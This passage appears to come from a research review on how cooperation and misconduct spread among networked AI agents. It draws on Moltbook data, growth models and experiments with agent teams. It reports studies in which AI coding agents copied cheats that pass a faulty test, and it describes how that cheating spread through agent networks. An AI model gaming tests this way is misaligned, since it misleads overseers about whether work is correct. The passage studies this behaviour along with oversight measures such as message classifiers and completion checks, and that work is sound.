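Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Given the sample size, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 3.5 per cent. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Resistance to copying in one setting may not carry over to another.

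Agents copied a cheat more often when it had succeeded, much as agents in the simulations copy high scorers. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record added that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. But cheats could also spread without succeeding, which proportional imitation would not allow. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and a third of the agents who then read the record still cheated. This is probably because even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the faulty test, and no honest solution can pass it.

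Whether the agents had adopted a new strategy or only reused a trick depended on what they remembered. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted then started a new problem with an empty record. If the conversation continued, 70 per cent of them cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen a cheat. If a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. So an agent that inherits its parent's whole conversation is much more likely to pick up the habit than one that receives a summary.

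### The spread through a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents always submitted honest code. The record the agents saw did not mark any submission as accepted. In the networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, 11 per cent of the other agents cheated in the round after the planted agent first cheated, and 30 per cent did three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

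Most of the first 11 per cent of agents to cheat cannot have copied the planted cheater, because it had only six neighbours, at most about 3 per cent of the agents who were free to choose. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when the record was empty. Seeing honest agents fail probably led several agents to start cheating independently, and the cheating then spread to their neighbours.

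Cheating also depended on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions in the network experiment followed the rule. Cheating spread somewhat further when links were random than when an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other (34 against 26 per cent), but the experiment was too small to establish this difference.

Every agent had six neighbours, so there were no hubs. Still, the finding that one example can be enough suggests a danger for them. If a share x of agents cheat and an agent reads the work of k neighbours, it sees at least one cheat with probability

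1 − (1 − x)ᵏ,

assuming the cheaters are spread evenly. With 1 per cent of agents cheating, that is 6 per cent for an agent with six neighbours, 33 per cent for one with 40 and 63 per cent for one with 100.

Hubs in the simulations look at only one neighbour per round, but an AI hub that reads everything its neighbours produce would be among the first agents to come across a cheat. If it copied the cheat, all its neighbours would see the hub cheat in the next round. Hubs should therefore either read only what they need or run on a model that has proved unlikely to cheat even when it would benefit. Such a model would make them similar to the committed cooperators in the theoretical work.

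### Whether good conduct spreads as readily

In Vaid's experiments, agents that never cheated did little to stop cheating by example alone. They made up a quarter of each network. Cheating still rose to 30 per cent when they stayed silent, but stayed at 12 per cent when they posted warnings that the test was faulty.

How well a warning worked depended heavily on where and when it was given. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, but 82 per cent did if it had. An honest agent's note inside the record, above its own code, had almost no effect. A second warning reduced cheating further. In a record with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Honest agents at the hubs would have an advantage because their warnings could reach many others early.

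However, honest code always failed the visible test in this experiment, so an agent that judged by results had a reason to copy the cheats. A test of whether AI agents copy good conduct as readily has to let good conduct succeed, as it does for cooperating hubs in the growth models.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, came closer to this. Their language-model agents fished from a shared stock that grows back if they leave enough fish. The agents saw how some of their peers had acted and what they had earned, and they could vote on a common rule. The researchers then removed one or both of these features and measured how many rounds passed before the stock ran out or an agent starved, up to a limit of 50:

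| What the agents could do | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Learn from their peers' results | 17.6 |
| Vote on a common rule | 27.1 |

Learning from successful peers barely helped. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may copy whoever has just had the biggest catch, which speeds up overfishing. Learning from peers worked better in some groups that started with altruistic norms, where the peers were better examples. Voting was especially effective in groups that started out selfish, which lasted 38 rounds on average. It was much less effective with GPT-4o, whose groups lasted about 17 rounds.

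Overfishing brings a fisher income immediately, while restraint benefits everyone but only later. A cooperating hub is better placed than a restrained fisher because it earns its higher income immediately and for itself. The fishing results therefore do not rule out agents copying such a hub, but they suggest that agents learning from recent earnings will spread whatever behavior brings income soonest.

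There is some evidence that AI agents respond to their neighbours' cooperation. Qiu's agents cooperated much more when their prompts reported how many neighbours had cooperated, and the Llama 4 agents on the students' networks mostly cooperated more when their neighbours did. These responses can sustain cooperation where it is already common, but they can just as easily reduce it. Because they depend on the number of cooperating neighbours, a hub's high income would give it no extra influence.

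### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines growth, chosen founders on the hubs and agents that can copy each other's strategies:

| Experiment | Copying between agents | Hubs | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | People saw earnings per link and ignored them | Up to 16 neighbours, nobody placed on them | No |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Agents saw earnings per link | Same network | No |
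| Qiu | Impossible, fixed personalities | Chosen personalities on the top 10 per cent | No |
| Huynh and colleagues | Calculated afterwards from payoffs | No network | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Agents saw their peers' results | No network | No |
| Vaid | Agents copied cheats | Six neighbours each | No |

A suitable experiment would start with a small group of cooperating agents and add defectors by preferential attachment. Agents would see their neighbours' total earnings and could rewrite their own strategies after each round. A second set of runs would give the founders as few links as the newcomers, to show how much the founders' position contributes to cooperation. The researchers should also measure cooperation on links that do not involve a founder, because founders could otherwise raise the average by having many partners, as in Qiu's experiment.

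The number of decisions in a run depends mainly on how fast the population grows. If it grows by a fraction g per round and every agent makes one decision per round, a run takes (final size − initial size)/g decisions. Repeating one of Gomez Portillo's runs, from 100 founders to 10,000 agents at g = 0.001, would take 9.9 million decisions by language models. Growing from 20 founders to 1,000 agents at g = 0.05 would take only 19,600, about as many as Vaid's experiments used in total. It would be sensible to check first, with simple simulated agents, whether 20 founders can survive such fast growth, which Gomez Portillo did not test.

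## Applying the conditions to deployed populations of AI agents

The growth models assume lasting hubs, agents that copy high-scoring neighbours, and newcomers that gain by exploiting others. Populations of AI agents in 2026 meet only some of these conditions, and which ones depends largely on who owns the agents.

Someone who owns every agent can run them as a fleet. Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, offers this as an experimental feature, described in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. A lead session creates other sessions, called teammates, gives them tasks and combines their results.

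The agents on Moltbook are a very different population. Moltbook is an online forum, opened on 28 January 2026, where AI agents with different owners post, comment and vote. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments that more than 120,000 agents wrote in the forum's first 40 days. Some of these users may have been people, because the site at first did little to check.

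| Condition in the growth models | Claude Code team | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Early agents become lasting hubs | The lead keeps its role for the whole session | Early agents got more attention, but most agents soon stopped |
| Hubs earn more | Agents have no income of their own | Agents have a public score, but its link to followers is disputed |
| Agents copy successful neighbours | Teammates start with shared files and usually the lead's model | Little evidence of copying, strong effects of a central file |
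| Newcomers are strangers | Mostly copies | Yes |
| Each agent gains by defecting | Not from the owner's point of view | Possibly, if the help has real value |

### Hubs and early arrivals

In a Claude Code team, the lead arrives first and no newcomer can take over its role. But the lead may not have more neighbours than its teammates, because they can also message each other. If all six agents in a team exchange messages, each has five neighbours, so there is no hub in the models' sense. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates, so these teams are also much smaller than the founding groups of 20 or 100 in the growth models.

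On Moltbook, hubs appeared within days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) mapped the replies among 17,417 agents on 2 February. The top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

It is less clear that the network is scale-free. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports an approximate power law for agents' activity, with an exponent of 1.70. *MoltGraph* (2026) gives exponents between 1.95 and 2.83 for the number of links, but a power law fits those data poorly. Still, the best-connected 1 per cent of the 11,874 agents in *MoltGraph* hold 10 to 12 per cent of the links, depending on how links are defined. The 100 founders in the earlier 10,000-agent example hold about the same share.

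Moltbook's hubs are mostly linked to agents with few links. Hou and Ji found this tendency was stronger than in networks where they shuffled the links but kept each agent's number of links the same. In the simulations, cooperating hubs relied on their links to each other, and Moltbook's hubs seem to have fewer of these than they would if the links were shuffled.

Most links also run in one direction. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3 per cent were mutual. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) ranked agents separately by how central they were as commenters and as recipients of comments. No agent was in the top 20 of both rankings. One account received comments from 288 agents but commented on the posts of only 12.

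If each comment link gave the recipient 3 points and took 1 from the commenter, this account would score 852, or 864 if it never commented at all. Its score would be high either way, so other agents could learn little from it about whether cooperating raises an agent's score. An agent that helped 1,000 others, by contrast, would get help back from only about 33 of them, and would have a net loss on those links unless r was above 30.

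Early agents got far more attention than later ones. Price and colleagues sorted agents by the date of their first post and found that the earliest quarter had received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the latest quarter. The medians were 21 and 1. Under preferential attachment, the earliest quarter would have only about 3.7 times as many links as the latest. The two ratios are hard to compare, because upvotes are not links and a few posts received enormous numbers of upvotes. Price and colleagues also suggest that the early accounts may have had more skilled operators or help from the platform, so preferential attachment may not be the reason they were more popular.

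Few agents stayed long enough to benefit from an early start. Of the agents that posted or commented at least five times, 92.7 per cent had stopped by the end of the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that influence on Moltbook was short-lived and that no agents became lasting centres of the network. The growth models assume that founders never leave, so someone would have to keep the founding agents running on Moltbook.

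### What a hub earns

Moltbook gives every agent a public karma score, which grows with upvotes. If agents preferred to follow others with high karma, this would resemble payoff-driven attachment. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers and concludes that agents do have this preference. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001.

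The second figure comes from a larger dataset, with more than 100,000 profiles, while Ting and colleagues had only 3,050 posts and the comments on them. But a few extreme accounts can hide a relationship that holds for most agents. In the larger dataset, the five agents with the most karma had 551,000 points between them but had written only about ten posts each.

The same dataset contains some evidence that high scorers attract more links. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma received 132 comments on average, compared with about five for all posts. This gap could arise even if agents don't prefer high scorers, because a post that many agents see will collect both comments and upvotes. Karma also differs from a payoff in the models, since it doesn't subtract what an agent gives up to help others.

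Limits on time and computing power affect hubs in both populations. From 31 January, Moltbook allowed each agent 100 comments a day. The most popular agent in Price and colleagues' data received comments from 423 others, so it would have needed more than four days to reply once to each. Such a limit caps what a hub gives up by cooperating but not what it receives, which helps its score but restricts how many agents it can support.

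In a Claude Code team, the user pays for all the agents' computing, and the cost rises in proportion to the number of agents. Anthropic also warns that larger teams need more coordination and that adding teammates eventually stops speeding up the work. Giving a lead more teammates therefore increases the user's costs, whereas a hub in the models earns more with every cooperating neighbour.

### Instructions that reach every agent at once

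Studies of Moltbook differ on how much its agents influence one another. Li and colleagues compared what agents wrote before and after feedback and contact with others, and found that the agents hardly adapted. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reports more social influence. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and they picked up the norms of particular communities. Both findings can be true, since an agent can post more often and adopt a community's style without changing its subjects. Neither study tested whether agents copy a successful neighbour's habit when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

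Many agents on Moltbook have a file called SOUL.md that describes their character. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent's behaviour depends mainly on this file and very little on social feedback, and editing the file can change that behaviour considerably. Some agents have permission to edit the file themselves, which would let them keep behaviour they had copied from other agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents that otherwise remember nothing from one session to the next.

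Moltbook's operators can change the behaviour of all agents through another file. Each agent downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carries out its steps. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived versions of this and two related files to compare behaviour before and after each change:

- On 8 February, new limits on agents in their first 24 hours reduced their average number of first-day actions by 88 per cent.
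- On 14 February, a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community cut such posts there from about 24,000 to 4,200 a day. Other posts fell too, so their share dropped only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent.
- Around 1 March, a new checklist told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and the number of posts fell by 48 per cent.

These comparisons have no control group, and other things changed on the site at the same time, but the sudden drop in first-day actions is hard to explain in any other way. General advice in the files had much less effect than limits and explicit steps. For instance, agents rarely upvoted comments, although the instructions had long encouraged them to upvote good content.

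A central file can change the whole population within half an hour, while imitation may need hundreds or thousands of rounds. But a central file also makes agents fail together. Suppose 100 founders each have a 1 per cent chance of switching to defection in a given month. If they switch independently, about one will defect, and the other 99 can bring it back to cooperation. If they all follow one file that has a 1 per cent chance of a harmful edit that month, either all of them switch or none do. The average number of defectors is the same, but after a bad edit no cooperators are left to copy, so 100 founders are no safer than one against this kind of failure.

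Updating a shared model carries the same risk. A Claude Code teammate keeps the model it started with, so choosing a different model affects only teammates created later. Operators of larger fleets could deliberately stagger updates, switching a few agents first to see how they behave.

### Copies and strangers

A new Claude Code teammate is nearly a copy of the lead. It loads the same project instructions and tools, and it runs on the lead's model unless the user or a setting specifies another. It receives only a prompt that the lead writes, not the lead's conversation. As in Vaid's experiments, this should make it less likely to pick up a bad habit from that conversation.

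Teammates can't create teammates of their own, so copying errors don't build up over generations. In the earlier example of growth from 100 to 10,000 agents with a 1 per cent error rate, copying only the founders would leave about 99 defectors instead of about 440.

The team also ends with the session, and the next team starts from the project files. A bad habit therefore disappears unless an agent has written it into those files. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes longer-lasting agents that share the maintenance of the company's code. Each has its own task and works on its own schedule, while people set the goals and review the output. Agents like these could interact with each other repeatedly, as the agents in the models do.

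Joining an open network takes little effort. To register on Moltbook, an agent sends the site one request, and its owner then confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The ERC-8004 registry, which Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, is meant to let agents that do business with strangers list their services and review each other on public blockchains. By mid-May 2026 it had more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains. Only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file and a working service, or roughly 12,000 agents in total.

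Newcomers that are strangers to the founders may still be copies of one another. Almost half of the agents on Ethereum registered in batches, the largest of which had 182 agents. The top 1 per cent of accounts owned 58.5 per cent of all agents on Ethereum, but only 12.1 per cent on BNB Smart Chain, where there were hardly any batches. Models in which newcomers join one at a time don't cover a batch of 182 identical defectors, which would outnumber a founding group of 100 on arrival.

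### When one owner holds every payoff

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player keeps its own payoff. If one operator owns both agents, an act of help that costs one agent 1 and gives the other 3 earns the operator 2. The operator therefore wants every agent to help whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, and this is worthwhile even without hubs.

But the operator can bring the dilemma back by using each agent's own results to decide which agents to remove, as with pruning, or which behaviour to reward in training. Using the team's total results instead avoids this.

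When agents have different owners, one may gain at another's expense, but the help they exchange must still be worth something. That is doubtful for most comments on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3 per cent received no upvotes. They also used a language model to classify how comments related to the posts they answered, and 64.6 per cent neither supported, disputed nor rephrased anything in the post. Trading computing time or checked results would fit the game much better.

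### Agents that share a model

Many owners may rely on the same few AI models, so their agents may act alike even though each owner keeps its own payoff. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case using a model in which a few providers each guide a share of the players. Players meet at random and do what their provider recommends, and each provider tries to maximise its own players' average payoff.

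In one example, two players who both cooperate get −2 each, and two who both defect get −4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One provider guides 90 per cent of the players and another guides the remaining 10 per cent. The large provider tells its players to cooperate because they mostly meet each other. The small provider tells its players to defect because they mostly meet the large provider's cooperators. The large provider's players average −2.3, and the small provider's average −0.4.

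In the donation game, the same reasoning gives a simple condition. If a provider guides a share p of all players and tells them all to cooperate, each pays c and receives pb on average from the others in the group. Cooperation therefore pays for the provider if

r > 1/p.

A provider needs a ratio above 10 if it has 10 per cent of the players, but only 1.11 if it has 90 per cent. On a network, p is the share of links from the provider's agents that lead to its own agents.

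This gives the single owner of a founding group less reason to cooperate as the network grows. At the start, all the founders' links lead to other founders, so p is 1. In the network of 10,000 agents with m = 4, founders have 80 links on average, and only about eight of these lead to other founders, so p falls to about 0.1. If nobody copied anyone, the owner would earn more by switching all founders to defection unless r was above 10. Copying can change this, because the owner loses income if other agents follow the founders into defection. The owner's reason to keep cooperating therefore depends on whether newcomers copy the founders.

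Providers can also sustain cooperation through the threat of punishment. Shaki and colleagues prove that if providers interact repeatedly and care enough about the future, they can come close to any achievable outcome that gives each provider more than the others could limit it to. The main obstacle is that providers can see what players did but not who guided them. If 1 per cent too many players defect, any of several providers could be responsible.

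In the proof, the providers solve this by examining one provider at a time. At random moments that the others can't predict, that provider makes a test move that changes what all its players do. If another provider is secretly deviating, its deviation will eventually coincide with a test. The combined change is then larger than the examined provider could have caused alone, so the others know that another provider is deviating and move on to examine the next provider. If changes occur too often but are never too large for one provider to have caused, the others punish the examined provider.

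This method requires players to follow their provider's recommendations and everyone to know what share of the players each provider guides. Those shares would be difficult to determine in a registry where one owner can hold many identities. Shaki and colleagues present the model as describing a possible future, since today's systems mostly aim to help each user separately.

The analysis suggests counting providers as well as agents when a population grows from 100 to 10,000 agents. If the same three providers guide all 10,000, growth has added no decision-makers and has only changed each provider's share of the population.

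### Growing from 100 agents to 10,000

The table shows how many imitation rounds this growth would take at three growth rates, and how long that would be if agents reconsidered their behaviour every 30 minutes, which is how often Moltbook's agents download their checklist.

| Growth per round, g | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 4,600 | 96 days |
| 0.01 | about 460 | just under 10 days |
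| 1 (doubling) | 7 | 3.5 hours |

At the slowest rate, newcomers have plenty of time to copy the founders, but the founders have to stay active for more than three months. In Price and colleagues' sample, only 13 per cent of agents were still active three days after their first post or comment. A group of 100 typical agents would have only 13 active members left before the population had grown by a sixth.

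If the population doubles every round, 100 defectors arrive before any agent can copy another. With m = 4, they bring 400 links, or about four for each founder. When b = 3 and c = 1, a founder with eight cooperating neighbours then scores 24 − 12 = 12. A newcomer linked to four founders also scores 12, so the average founder has no advantage. At g = 0.01, only one defector arrives before the first round. The four founders it links to score about 24 − 9 = 15 each, more than the defector's 12.

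Doubling the population threatens cooperation much less if the newcomers are copies of existing agents. If each newcomer copies a randomly chosen agent with a 1 per cent error rate, a group that starts with only cooperators will have about 3.4 per cent defectors after seven doublings. For an operator who creates thousands of agents in an afternoon, what the new agents copy therefore matters more than how fast they arrive.

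Moltbook's early growth shows that the frequency of updates also matters. The number of agents active each day rose from about 200 in late January to more than 15,000 in early February. If that took ten days, the population grew by about 7.5 per cent between checks, which were four hours apart until 5 February. With checks every 30 minutes, it would have grown by 0.9 per cent between checks, which is within the range that Gomez Portillo tested (up to 5 per cent per round). More frequent checks only help if agents use them to reconsider whom to copy, and Moltbook's checklist doesn't include that step.

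### Controlling agents directly

Anyone who can create 100 cooperating founders in a fleet can usually also write the instructions for every later agent, so they have little need to seed cooperation. Seeding matters more to someone who owns a few agents in an open network and can't control the rest.

Claude Code lets a user run a program whenever a teammate tries to mark a task as complete, and the program can block completion and send the teammate feedback. If cooperation means checking a partner's results, the user can require evidence of the check before any task counts as finished. This works without hubs or imitation, but its effectiveness depends on how well the program can detect empty checks.

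Fixing the lead's behaviour would make it a committed cooperator, but not necessarily a good supervisor. For example, users can have teammates plan their work before starting, but Claude Code approves each plan as soon as it reaches the lead's session, without the lead reviewing it. In one of the tool's permission modes, a separate classifier reviews messages between agents and can block them before delivery. Such a filter could also stop harmful habits from spreading through messages.

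The operator of an open platform can limit newcomers instead. Moltbook's rules of 8 February allowed an agent three posts, 20 comments and one new community in its first 24 hours. A cap on early contacts might help founders for the same reason that starting newcomers with a single link does, and the platform wouldn't need to know which newcomers are defectors. An owner could get around the cap by registering more agents.

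Screening newcomers by reputation is harder. Xiong and colleagues found that it cost a median of about 5 cents to build up or ruin a reputation on Ethereum, and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being coordinated fake identities. Removing their reviews left 16 per cent of the rated agents on Ethereum, and 78 and 87 per cent on the other two blockchains, with no valid review. A cooperator that chose its partners by these ratings could easily end up helping defectors.

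An operator could also try to influence the agents from outside. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, simulated this on a scale-free network of 80 agents. A language model proposed messages, and a selection rule chose which to send. When the rule selected only for cooperation, it chose messages aimed at the hubs every time, and 87 per cent of agents cooperated. With rules against frightening or misleading messages, and limits on how strongly messages could affect agents, 77 per cent cooperated. By the simulation's formula, an average agent that received no messages would cooperate about 65 per cent of the time.

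The stronger influence reduced the agents' autonomy, but this follows from the simulation's definition of autonomy as something that falls with exposure to messages. The agents didn't copy successful neighbours or respond to payoffs. The result therefore doesn't show that steering hubs would work in a population where defection earns a higher payoff, or that hubs are better targets than other agents.

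Where nobody controls all the agents, their owners could change the game. *CoopEval* (2026) warns that making models more prosocial may not hold up against real incentives as the models become more capable, and it tests mechanisms that make cooperation the rational choice. One is a mediator to which players can delegate their decisions. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. With b = 3 and c = 1, two agents that delegate get 2 each. An agent that refuses and defects gets 0 from a partner that has delegated, so it can't gain by refusing. Unlike a cooperative seed, a mediator can work with only two agents and needs no imitation, but both owners have to trust it to follow its announced rule.
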